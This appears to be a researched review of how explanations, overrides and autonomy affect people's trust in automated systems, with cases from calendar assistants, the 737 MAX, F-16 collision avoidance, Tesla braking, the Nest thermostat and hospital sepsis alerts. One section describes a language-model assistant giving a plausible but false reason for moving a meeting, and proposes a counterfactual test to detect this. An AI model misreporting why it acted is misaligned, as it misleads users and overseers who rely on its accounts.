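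Rodriguez concludes that explanations and control make people trust a system too much, and that making the system less reliable can counter this by forcing them to think. The first claim is plausible, but the experiments measured knowledge, not trust. People may equally have learned less because the extra features took up their attention. In the film experiment, the filters may also have skewed their view of the database. Rodriguez himself suggests that a horror fan could come to think horror is the highest-rated genre this way.

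The case for making the calendar assistant less reliable is weaker, and the evidence doesn't justify doing so. Lower reliability alone reduced learning in both experiments. When the experimenters combined it with explanations, control or both, estimated learning improved in three of six comparisons and got worse in the other three.

An earlier experiment may help explain why the features had any effect. It presented the Dining Guru as a tool instead of an agent, and people learned about equally in every condition. Rodriguez suspects that people stop learning when something seems to be a competent agent, and that explanations and controls add to that impression. But this compares separate experiments, so other differences between them could explain the result.

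### When the explanation isn't the cause

In the car experiments, the event that triggered the brakes also triggered the message "Obstacle ahead", so the explanation was bound to be true. An explanation from an agent built on a language model isn't guaranteed to be true. If the organiser asks why it moved the meeting, the model answers as it answers anything else, by producing a likely continuation of the text it has been given. That text may include the client's email and a log of the agent's actions, but the log doesn't record which information led the agent to move the meeting.

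tianpan.co's *The Explainability Trap* (2026), a blog post for software engineers, puts the problem strongly: asking a model for an explanation "produces text that looks like an explanation". The post is an argument and not a measurement, and it overstates the case if it means that such accounts are never accurate. A model that read "I can't make Tuesday" and then moved a Tuesday meeting will probably give the right reason. The difficulty is that a wrong reason would sound just as good.

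Suppose the assistant chose Thursday at four only because it was the first free time in a list. When the organiser asks why, it replies that it was protecting everyone's lunch hour, so she believes that it avoids lunchtimes. A week later it books a meeting at half past twelve, and she is more confused than if it had given her no explanation.

The explanation she needs depends on how she will use it. To decide whether to keep the new time, she needs a good reason that is true, even if it played no part in the assistant's choice. If the client can't come on Tuesday, the meeting should move. To predict what the assistant will do next, she needs to know what actually caused the move. A link to the client's email lets her check that the client can't come, but not whether the email prompted the move.

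A developer can test an assistant's explanation by removing the stated reason and rerunning the decision. If the explanation for choosing Thursday at four is that it protected lunch, the developer can use a copy of the calendar where nobody has a lunch hour. If the assistant still picks Thursday at four, lunch was probably not the reason. Each version needs several runs, because language models can respond differently to the same input, and the simulation has to be close enough to the real office. Few users could run this test themselves, but users could benefit from a record of what the assistant read, which limits applied and what it changed. If ordinary software makes the record, the model can't add false details to it, though the record still can't reveal the model's reasons.

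### Trust without explanations

If explanations can be annoying, false or persuasive for the wrong reasons, perhaps trust should rest on something else. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that it should for opaque systems in medicine and, above all, in war. He argues that people working with such systems should think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs, rather than users.

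Wood first argues that trust has never required transparency, since people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. A weapon system that passed every test under many conditions, and held back whenever civilians were nearby, could earn a reputation as capable, reliable and even ethical while remaining a black box. These are three of Malle and Ullman's four kinds of trust. Wood doubts that a machine could achieve the fourth, sincerity.

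Wood adds that explanations can't create trust where there is none, because they help only people who already trust the system and believe them. A system that offers no explanations may even seem more honest, since people know they must use their own judgment. A system that explains everything will sometimes give false explanations, which he thinks damage trust more than missing ones.

A dog's handler can't say how the dog reaches its decisions but knows it well enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood wants the handlers of an AI system to be involved from its training onwards. During training, they should see the data, watch the mistakes and try to trick or break the system, so that they learn where it fails. In the field, they would decide whether to use it and answer for the results. Afterwards, they would help find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

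The experiments give the argument some support. The drivers in Körber's study understood their car better but did not trust it significantly more, so better understanding does not automatically increase trust. The trivia teams learned from experience which AIs to rely on, although they got feedback much faster than an organiser would.

The cockpit studies are the hardest evidence for Wood to explain. The experienced pilots were familiar with their aircraft, yet many misunderstood what the automatic throttle would do in a rare emergency. Trying to break the system during training is a good way to address this, because it deliberately creates the rare cases. It also suggests that exposure to failures, rather than familiarity itself, is what helps.

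Wood's comparison with pets has the same weakness, because familiarity, like an explanation, can raise trust without making it more accurate. Owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but Wood concedes in a footnote that they are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting what the animals will do.

Software also differs from dogs in ways that affect familiarity. Wood notes that a fault in a networked system can spread to many machines at once, and that one mistake may reveal a flaw in all of them. An update can also make a handler's feel for the system out of date. Wood would give handlers a say in such changes. An army could arrange that, but a customer with an office subscription could not. The organiser can't attend the assistant's training either, and her five colleagues never chose to work with it.

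The dog also gives its handler a great deal of feedback through its posture, its movements and where it looks. People need feedback to become familiar with a machine too, and an assistant that moves meetings silently gives them hardly any. They would still need some account of what the system is doing, even if it never explained why.

Wood accepts that explanations could help an experienced handler predict a system, but also that they could give her a false sense of security and dull her instincts. Only research comparing real teams with and without explanations could settle which effect is stronger. A fair experiment would give every team the same hours of practice, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail, but give explanations to only half the teams. The experimenters would then plant errors and count how many each half caught in time.

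## What has happened in aircraft, cars and homes?

People who use real products can be in danger and may have to live with a system for a year, unlike drivers in a simulator or students in a one-hour experiment. But real-world cases rarely include a comparison group, so they are better for showing how confusion, distrust and harm arise than for measuring how much an override or an explanation would help.

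There are useful records of four systems that act without a person's approval: a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, a collision-avoidance system on the F-16 fighter, Tesla's cruise control and the Nest thermostat. The two aircraft systems are fixed automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Tesla's cruise control interprets camera images, and the Nest learns a schedule from the people in the house, so both are closer to today's AI.

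Fixed automation can still show how people react when a machine does something unexpected, and whether they can find and use a control under pressure. It is a poor guide to how hard an AI system is to explain, because engineers could have described the main rules of either aircraft system in a page or two.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It did so repeatedly before the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed everyone on board. The report on the first crash by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, describes how MCAS worked (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019).

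MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail that pivots to balance the aircraft. Pilots call this adjustment trim. Boeing designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres with the nose high, where it made the control column harder to pull back and the aircraft less likely to pitch up further. It could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up. It lowered the nose if the measured angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, exceeded a threshold that varied with speed.

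The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side. A single faulty sensor could therefore trigger MCAS even if the other was working.

Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display a warning, "AOA DISAGREE", when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. By mistake, the display software showed the warning only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. Lion Air had not chosen the indicator, so its pilots never saw the warning.

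The warning would have been a weak explanation anyway. Its checklist mentioned possible errors in airspeed and altitude but included no steps for pilots to take. Pilots would have learned that a sensor was wrong, but not that the sensor could move the stabiliser.

The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Boeing had nevertheless assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds. Its simulator tests never included MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down, as it did on the Lion Air flight.

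### Which controls stopped MCAS?

The pilots had three obvious ways to respond, with very different results.

| Pilot's action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pull back on the control column | The stabiliser kept moving |
| Press the electric trim switches on the control wheel | The movement stopped or reversed, but MCAS could start again after a five-second delay |
| Move a stabiliser cutout switch | The trim motor lost power, so MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser |

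Pilots naturally pull back on the control column when the nose falls, and on other 737s this also stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work during manoeuvres in which the pilot was pulling back. An experienced 737 pilot could therefore pull back as usual and find that the stabiliser kept pushing the nose down.

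The trim switches worked only briefly. MCAS was supposed to return the stabiliser to its original position once a real nose-high manoeuvre had ended, but a broken sensor could report a high angle for the whole flight, so MCAS kept activating. KNKT explains that the design relied on pilots trimming until the aircraft was fully back in balance. If they stopped too early, the errors could add up. For example, if each activation moved the stabiliser two units and the pilot reversed only one and a half, the aircraft would be two units out of balance after four rounds.

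The cutout switches solved this problem, but they also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so the crew then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand. Pilots also had to realise that the stabiliser was the problem before they would know to use the switches.

### The crew that recovered

A different Lion Air crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the day before the crash, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. Engineers had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. As soon as the aircraft left the ground, the control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and it kept shaking until landing about 96 minutes later. The captain compared the instruments, found that his own were wrong and handed control to the first officer.

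While the captain was reaching for a checklist, a third pilot in the spare cockpit seat told him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said that the column felt heavy. Each time he stopped trimming, the stabiliser moved the nose down again a few seconds later. After the third time, the captain decided that he had a runaway stabiliser, an emergency that already had its own procedure, and used the cutout switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor. When he turned the motor back on a few minutes later, the stabiliser started moving the nose down again almost at once. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

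Recognising the symptom was enough for this crew to stop MCAS, even without knowing about the system. It may have helped that a third person was in the cockpit and that the fault resembled one the captain already knew.

Without an explanation, the captain could not give the next crew an accurate warning. In his safety report, he wrote that the Speed Trim System was running in the wrong direction and that he suspected a difference in airspeed readings was the cause. MCAS was part of the Speed Trim System, but he had the wrong cause. In the maintenance log, he reported disagreements in airspeed and altitude and a warning light about the feel of the controls. He did not mention that the control column had been shaking, which he thought was a result of the other problems, or that he had used the cutout switches. The aircraft flew again the next morning and crashed.

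AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the malfunction led to interactions "which the flight crew did not understand or know how to resolve". That cockpit also had the cutout switches to override the system, but the pilots did not recognise in time that they needed them.

### When pilots had instructions

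The Ethiopian crash is a harder case because pilots had some information by then. After the Lion Air crash, regulators ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for handling stabiliser movements that pilots had not commanded. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* points out that regulators did not order formal training.

On flight 302, the left sensor failed about ten seconds after the pilots raised the nose for takeoff. The engines stayed at takeoff thrust for the whole six-minute flight. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew found it increasingly difficult and eventually impossible to resist MCAS with the control column or the electric trim.

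Investigators disagree about whether the pilots could have saved the aircraft. The official Ethiopian report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), attributes the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS and describes the activation as unrecoverable, according to the summary in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* (2023). The US National Transportation Safety Board replied that the crew could have recovered by managing the event properly and following the procedures of the time. The French investigators, BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about MCAS but criticised their analysis of the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS activated.

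Both sides could be partly right. A control that works early in an emergency may not work a few minutes later, when the aircraft is badly out of balance. The American argument is also about what a crew could do by following the procedures, not how many crews would manage it with a shaking column, conflicting instruments and no practice at the fault. The pilots had a written explanation, but they still had to connect it with what was happening in front of them.

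### What Boeing changed

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors before it acts, according to the company's *737 Updates*. It can activate only once, and it can't push the nose down more than a pilot can counteract with the control column alone. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also required new display software so that pilots see the warning when the sensors disagree, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

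Boeing says that pilots "continue to have the ability to override MCAS at any time". They could already do so with the cutout switches, but since the redesign they can also do it just by pulling back on the column, which they would do anyway. The redesign also prevents a single bad sensor from activating MCAS, which makes the override less important.

The crashes are strong evidence that poorly calibrated autonomy can cause confusion and harm. They provide almost no evidence about distrust, because the Lion Air pilots had never heard of the system and so could not distrust it.

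### An F-16 that takes the controls

F-16 pilots know that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, can take control without asking and fly the aircraft away from the ground. Richardson, Truong and colleagues, in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, describe collisions with the ground as the leading cause of F-16 and pilot losses. Some happen because a pilot blacks out in a tight turn, and others because a conscious pilot loses track of the terrain.

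Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the ground. It waits until it is almost too late to avoid a crash, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. Before it acts, two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's display move towards each other. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick and gets control back once the aircraft is safe.

The US Air Force began using Auto-GCAS in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reports that by 2016 the system was credited with saving four lives. One of those saved was a pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard, and the Air Force declassified the pilot's cockpit footage.

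Researchers have studied trust in the system from several sides. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) talked to the engineers who had developed it, and attributed its success partly to close agreement between the engineers and the test pilots. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied the test pilots. Their trust depended on several things:

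- The system rarely stepped in when a pilot didn't need it.
- The escape manoeuvre resembled what a pilot would have chosen to do.
- Training let pilots see and check for themselves that the system was reliable.

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, then interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots during the system's wider use. They asked the pilots how their opinions had developed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard about it, and whether it had changed how they flew.

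### Why taking control did not destroy trust

The first of the test pilots' reasons fits the rule for when a system should act or ask. An unwanted manoeuvre close to the ground could be dangerous, so the system should be nearly certain that the pilot wants its help before it acts. Auto-GCAS waits until the alternative is almost always a crash, when the pilot almost certainly wants help. Asking first would not work, because the pilot may be unconscious and there is no time for an answer.

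Waiting also makes the action easier to understand. A conscious pilot who sees the ground rushing up doesn't need to be told why the aircraft has just climbed, and the manoeuvre is familiar. A Lion Air pilot, however, had no way of seeing that a sensor on the outside of the aircraft was giving a false reading.

Lyons attributes some of the difference to shared intent, meaning that pilot and system have the same goal. In Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, he contrasts Auto-GCAS with the cartoon paper clip that used to pop up on computer screens, which had "zero shared intent with its users and got in their way". People disliked the paper clip even though it did far less without permission than Auto-GCAS does.

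The override probably matters less here than it first appears to, because the pilots with the most to gain from the system are unconscious and can't override it. The override may reassure pilots who are awake, but none of the studies compared versions of the system with and without one, so its effect on trust is unknown.

The evidence has other gaps. Engineers and test pilots had helped develop the system and may have been unusually favourable towards it. Lyons and Cacanindin worked on all three studies, so the studies are not independent of one another. Most importantly, pilots were judging a system that worked. If a bad sensor had repeatedly made Auto-GCAS pull up aircraft that were in no danger, shared intent might have mattered little to them.

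### Cars that brake for nothing

Tesla drivers complained of false alarms of this kind, which they called phantom braking, in which Model 3 and Model Y cars slowed suddenly with nothing in the way. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating in February 2022. Its opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints and estimates that the investigation covered 416,000 cars. When NHTSA wrote to Tesla that May, it had 758 reports (NHTSA, 2022).

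NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. Its closing summary, also called *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 incident reports, excluding duplicates. Most of the reports came from Tesla's own records.

Drivers typically described their cars slowing by 10–20 miles per hour within one to three seconds while cruise control was on at motorway speeds. Many reported clear weather and shadows on the road. An earlier NHTSA statement, quoted in Cihak's *NHTSA is asking Tesla for more information after 'phantom braking' complaints*, said the braking came "without warning, at random, and often repeatedly in a single drive cycle". The same cars have a separate emergency braking system that sounds and displays a collision warning when it activates, but phantom braking gave drivers no such clue to what the car had reacted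 to.

Drivers could usually override the braking by pressing the accelerator. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11485651*, one owner did this at 70–80 miles per hour and drove on. The accelerator was a better override than the 737's cutout switches in one important way, because drivers already knew where it was and what it did.

NHTSA identified no collisions. It closed the case because the cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough to make the car behind hit them. How close the cars get still depends on the driver behind. If a car loses 15 miles per hour over two seconds, a following car that does not slow down gets about 7 metres closer in that time, and another 7 metres closer every second after that. NHTSA also says that closing the case does not mean it has ruled out a safety defect.

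### Did drivers lose trust?

In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11471539*, a car owner turned off cruise control after the car braked suddenly for the third time on one trip. The owner and their partner drove about six hours home without it the next day, and were reluctant to try it again any time soon, even though the brakes had always released and there had been no crash. An override can evidently protect people from harm without persuading them to keep using the system.

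This distrust was reasonable, because after three false alarms on one drive there may well be another. But people who complain to a regulator are not typical drivers, so we can't tell from the complaints how many others stopped using cruise control or got used to keeping a foot over the accelerator. We can't tell from Koo and colleagues' experiment either, because their simulated car braked only for real obstacles. A better experiment would include false braking, give some drivers an explanation, and record who still used the feature a month later.

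Complaints have become rare. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Two software updates that Tesla released in early 2022 to reduce the problem may have worked. However, complaints had also risen after recalls and news stories, so they partly reflected public attention. Some drivers may also have stopped using cruise control and so had no new incidents to report.

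Tesla's data partly explain the problem. Some of the pattern coincided with a change in mid-2021, when the company stopped using radar alongside cameras and relied on cameras alone. A driver who had learned how the older cars behaved could have found that a newer one behaved differently.

### A thermostat that learned the wrong lesson

A thermostat's errors are much less serious, but people live with them every day. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had bought the first version of the Nest. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks.

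The Nest thermostat had two features that acted without confirmation from the user. Auto-Schedule tracked when people changed the temperature, produced a heating and cooling schedule after about a week, and kept revising it. Auto-Away changed the temperature to save energy if a motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours.

People could turn the temperature up or down at any time, edit the schedule on their phones, or switch off either feature. They had far more control than the pilots and much more time to use it, but some still felt powerless. One man turned the temperature down while his pregnant daughter was visiting, and the Nest treated this as a lasting preference. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. He had been happy with the Nest six months earlier and was now thinking of removing it.

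His override changed the temperature immediately, but the Nest also learned from it how to set the temperature on later days, which he didn't want. He had no simple way to tell it that this was an exception. Another user called his Nest "arrogant" because it changed the temperature back after he had set it for the evening.

### What Nest users misunderstood

Many people could not tell what the Nest thermostat had learned or whether it was still learning. One man deleted some temporary settings from his schedule, and the Nest then seemed to stop learning. He never found out why and assumed it was probably his fault. Some users of AI agents similarly blamed their own inexperience when the agent froze.

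Another man's Nest thermostat stopped detecting when his house was empty. He suspected that he had taught it this by telling it too often that he was at home. Months later he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place to detect movement. His first theory was sensible because the thermostat learns from its users. When any past action might have changed a system's behaviour, users have many more possible causes to consider.

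A third man was working at home when the temperature rose to about 80°F (27°C), because Auto-Away had registered him as out. He switched the feature off, but was so unsure this would work that he walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. He regretted switching Auto-Away off but left it off, because he expected it to fail again.

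As was common, he distrusted one function but kept using the rest. People unhappy with the learned schedule usually corrected it by hand. One erased the whole schedule and started again, limiting himself to three changes a day so that the Nest would have less to misinterpret. Another wrote his own schedule because he didn't want the Nest to learn from his family, who he thought chose wasteful temperatures. Like the calendar assistant, the thermostat served several people, and one of them had decided whose preferences it should follow.

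### Why most people kept it

Most participants were satisfied with the Nest overall. They liked its design and being able to change the temperature from bed, and only one of the 19 households had abandoned it. Yang and Newman name nine participants, many with regular routines, who thought the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight who thought it learned badly. Being satisfied with the Nest therefore did not necessarily mean trusting its learning features.

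The features did not clearly save energy. In four of the ten households that kept diaries, Auto-Away at least once failed to turn on when everyone was out, so the Nest heated or cooled an empty home. People who saved energy seemed to do so mainly by watching their usage and choosing more economical settings themselves. Many became less attentive as the novelty wore off.

The participants were mostly well-off and interested in technology, and 18 of the 19 main users were men. People who had not chosen the thermostat might have been less willing or able to work around its mistakes. The study is also from 2012, so it is better evidence about the problem of learning from corrections than about thermostats on sale now.

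Yang and Newman suggest letting users mark a change as an exception, so that the Nest applies it but doesn't learn from it. They admit that people may not know at the time whether a change is exceptional. They also suggest giving small explanations while people are using the device for something else, because few people want to spend time studying a thermostat.

### How the four systems compare

| | Could people predict it? | Could they tell why it acted? | Could they stop it? | What did they gain? |
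|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS before the crashes | No; the Lion Air crew didn't know it existed | No | Yes, if they identified the fault in time | Nothing they were likely to notice |
| Auto-GCAS | Mostly; it acts only when a crash is close | Usually, if conscious | Yes, if conscious | Protection from a fatal crash |
| Tesla's cruise control | Not when it braked for nothing | No | Yes, with the accelerator | Less work on long drives |
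| Nest | Sometimes, especially with a regular routine | Often not | Yes, but it might learn from the correction | Comfort and easy control |

All four systems had an override, so having one can't explain why people trusted some of them more than others. The problems that the override left in place seem more important. A pilot could stop MCAS with the trim switches, a Tesla driver could stop the braking with the accelerator, and a Nest user could turn the temperature back. But the bad sensor reading, the misread shadow or the mistaken lesson could remain and cause the same action again. Only a more drastic step, such as switching the function off, would reliably prevent that.

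People also seem more willing to accept a system that benefits them. Nest owners put up with poor learning because they liked the rest of the product, and F-16 pilots have an obvious reason to value a system that can save their lives. According to Aviation Week, Boeing added MCAS for certification reasons, so pilots would have lost little without it.

Auto-GCAS, the most trusted system, was also the most predictable, among the most useful, and the only one whose users were professionally trained in how it worked. Because it had all these advantages, the comparison can't show which mattered most. But the comparison is evidence against the simple claim that people won't trust a machine that takes control from them.

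## What has happened in hospitals?

Most of the AI that hospital staff use raises alerts and leaves a person to decide what to do. It runs in the electronic health record, where it often predicts which patients have sepsis or scores how much nursing care each patient needs, according to union nurses in Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors try to treat early.

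In practice, hospital staff may have little choice about following an AI system's alert. Scientific American describes a case in which a Nevada hospital's AI system flagged a woman in the emergency room for sepsis. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told nurse Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart noticed that the woman had a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were not working properly, and warned that the extra fluid could build up in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and insisted. Hart refused, and a physician gave the patient a drug instead.

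The software only raised an alert, but hospital protocol and a supervisor turned it into an order. A system becomes autonomous in practice when policy, workload or fear of discipline makes it so hard to disagree that people carry out its recommendations anyway. Hart had to defy a supervisor to refuse, and a nurse with less than his 14 years of experience might not have done so. This is one case, and journalists are more likely to hear about a refusal that turned out well.

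### An alert that doctors could dismiss

Doctors had much more freedom with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who used it at a 285-bed community hospital.

All 20 clinicians thought TREWS was better than the hospital's previous alert, which had followed fixed rules. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it prompted staff to order another blood test every time someone opened the patient's chart, even after a doctor had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis.

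TREWS calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from patterns in five years of records from three hospitals. When it raised an alert, a doctor could confirm the diagnosis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrived. The same screen listed the measurements the model had used, with stars next to the most important. The developers chose these by replacing each value with the population average and checking how much the predicted risk changed. The stars therefore reflected the model's actual calculation, whereas an explanation written by a language model may not reflect how that model reached its answer.

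Clinicians made little use of this information. They rarely had time to study it and did not think knowing the model's logic in a particular case would change their decision. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the old alert did.

The clinicians partly misunderstood the system but trusted it for other reasons. They had watched how it behaved with different patients, and colleagues or department heads had recommended it. Some had seen how the developers tested it. The development team had also explained the system before launch, run it only in the emergency department for about four months, attended staff meetings and added a button for questions. People can evidently trust a system they partly misunderstand if they have good evidence about its results and someone to ask.

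Clinicians who have not yet used an alert may want more detail. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, staff at a hospital planning a sepsis alert asked how developers had built the model and which factors it used to make predictions. Those who already knew something about such models viewed them much more favourably. Both sets of interviews suggest that an explanation during training may build more trust than one attached to each alert.

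The doctors who used TREWS said they followed their own judgment when they disagreed with it. An alert might make them consider another diagnosis, but they denied that it swayed them. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, so their accounts are better evidence that they felt free to disagree than that the alerts had no effect.

Doctors could also check the alerts. At the clinicians' request, the developers set TREWS to send an alert only after a sign of organ trouble appeared. This gave up some of the advantage of early prediction, but a doctor at the bedside could then see what had prompted the alert. F-16 pilots benefit similarly from a collision-avoidance system that acts only when the ground is dangerously close.

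Some clinicians still worried that colleagues would rely on the tool instead of thinking for themselves. Several feared that regulators would use such systems to standardise care even where a clinician disagreed, which would take away the freedom clinicians valued.

The interviews have several limits. They covered one hospital, and everyone interviewed had used TREWS for at least six months and agreed to talk about it. Henry and another researcher on the study have a financial interest in the system through a licence agreement. The choice to confirm, dismiss or pause belonged to doctors and others who can order treatment, so the study is weaker evidence of how much freedom nurses felt they had.

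### Did TREWS help patients?

Henry and colleagues also report that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over two years of use at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Clinicians therefore kept responding to the system even though they did not accept most of its alerts.

The freedom to dismiss alerts also led to mistakes. Clinicians confirmed only 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who turned out to have sepsis. They were more likely to dismiss a correct alert when the case was complex or the symptoms were unusual, which is also when a second opinion might have helped most.

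Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at the five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences between patients. This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies a fall from about 18 deaths per 100 patients to about 14. Doctors also ordered the first antibiotic nearly two hours sooner for these patients, according to the AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*.

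The study did not randomize how quickly doctors responded. Doctors may confirm an alert fastest when the illness is straightforward, and those patients may be more likely to survive anyway. The researchers adjusted for severity but could not adjust for everything a doctor notices at the bedside. They also compared fast responses with slow or missing ones, so the result doesn't show how patients would have fared without TREWS, or with a version that doctors could not dismiss.

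The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that provides stronger evidence on alerts themselves. Researchers randomly assigned groups of patients to an AI alert or to ordinary care. About 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the other group. Only three of the 11 studies in the review measured what happened after hospitals put an alert into use, while the other eight only developed and validated a model.

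### When nurses have to follow the alert

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal investigated what happens when nurses disagree with an algorithm. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises the case of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. But hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert unless a physician approved an override.

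A doctor using TREWS could dismiss an alert on his own authority, while Beebe had to find a physician and persuade him. Becker's also raises the question of whether hospitals should discipline nurses for wrong decisions. If they did, a nurse who wrongly overrode an alert would bear some of the consequences herself, but one who wrongly followed an alert could point to the rule, and her patient would bear most of the harm. A nurse might therefore follow an alert even when she was fairly sure it was wrong.

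Beebe also complained about BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, which her hospital introduced in 2023. She found its alerts vague and hard to act on, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. In a union magazine, she said the sepsis warning also missed patients: "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off" (National Nurses United). Much of the press coverage relies on Beebe, so it can't show how common her experience is.

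National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US, ran a much larger survey, collecting responses from over 2,300 registered nurses and members between January and March 2024. ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* reports that 60% disagreed with the statement that they trusted their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. This is distrust of hospital managers, which can exist even if the software works well.

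Half of the survey's respondents had employers who used algorithms to produce acuity scores, which estimate how sick patients are and how much nursing care they need (Advisory Board, 2024). Of those nurses, 69% said their own assessments differed from the computer's. The scores depend on nurses keeping records up to date. Nurses on a busy ward may fall behind, so a score could be too low just when the ward needs more staff. The survey did not establish whether the nurses or the scores were right.

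The union, which represents 225,000 nurses, has a stake in these answers because it opposes short staffing and used the results to call for an immediate pause on AI in health care (National Nurses United). The number of respondents equals about 1% of its membership, and nurses with a grievance were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages are a poor guide to American nurses in general.

Other surveys found more enthusiasm. In McKinsey's *The pulse of nurses' perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery*, 64% of nurses wanted more AI tools in their work. In a March 2024 American Nurses Foundation survey, included in McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI*, 38% of nurses considered AI very risky for diagnosis and clinical decisions, but only 18% considered it very risky for improving productivity. Many nurses seem to want help with their workload but seem wary of tools that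 compete with their judgment.

Some newer tools replace conversations between people. The union objects to computer-generated reports that replace handovers between nurses, and to chatbots that replace triage nurses, who decide which patients need care first. At handover, a nurse can question a colleague and hear what worried her about a patient. If a report leaves that out, the next nurse doesn't know there is anything to override. This risk is plausible, but the union's objections don't establish how often such tools make mistakes.

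### Do false alarms explain the distrust?

Perhaps staff distrust alerts simply because most are wrong. Albert Wu, who worked on both TREWS studies, told the AMA that most earlier systems had been wrong much more often than right. "Those false alarms undermine confidence," he said.

The best-known example is the sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of health records. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* also gives a figure of 13% for Yale's hospitals, where the model produced over 140,000 alerts in ten months. Nurses there now complete the required checks for over 90% of patients flagged by AgileMD's competing tool. AgileMD has an interest in this comparison. Yale also tracks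 whether staff complete the checks, so the high figure could reflect pressure as well as trust.

*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that a widely used commercial model, apparently Epic's, caught 33% of sepsis cases in a test on 38,455 hospital stays, and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 stays, these results would mean about 22 correct alerts, 159 false alarms and 44 missed cases, so nurses would be right to expect most alerts to be wrong.

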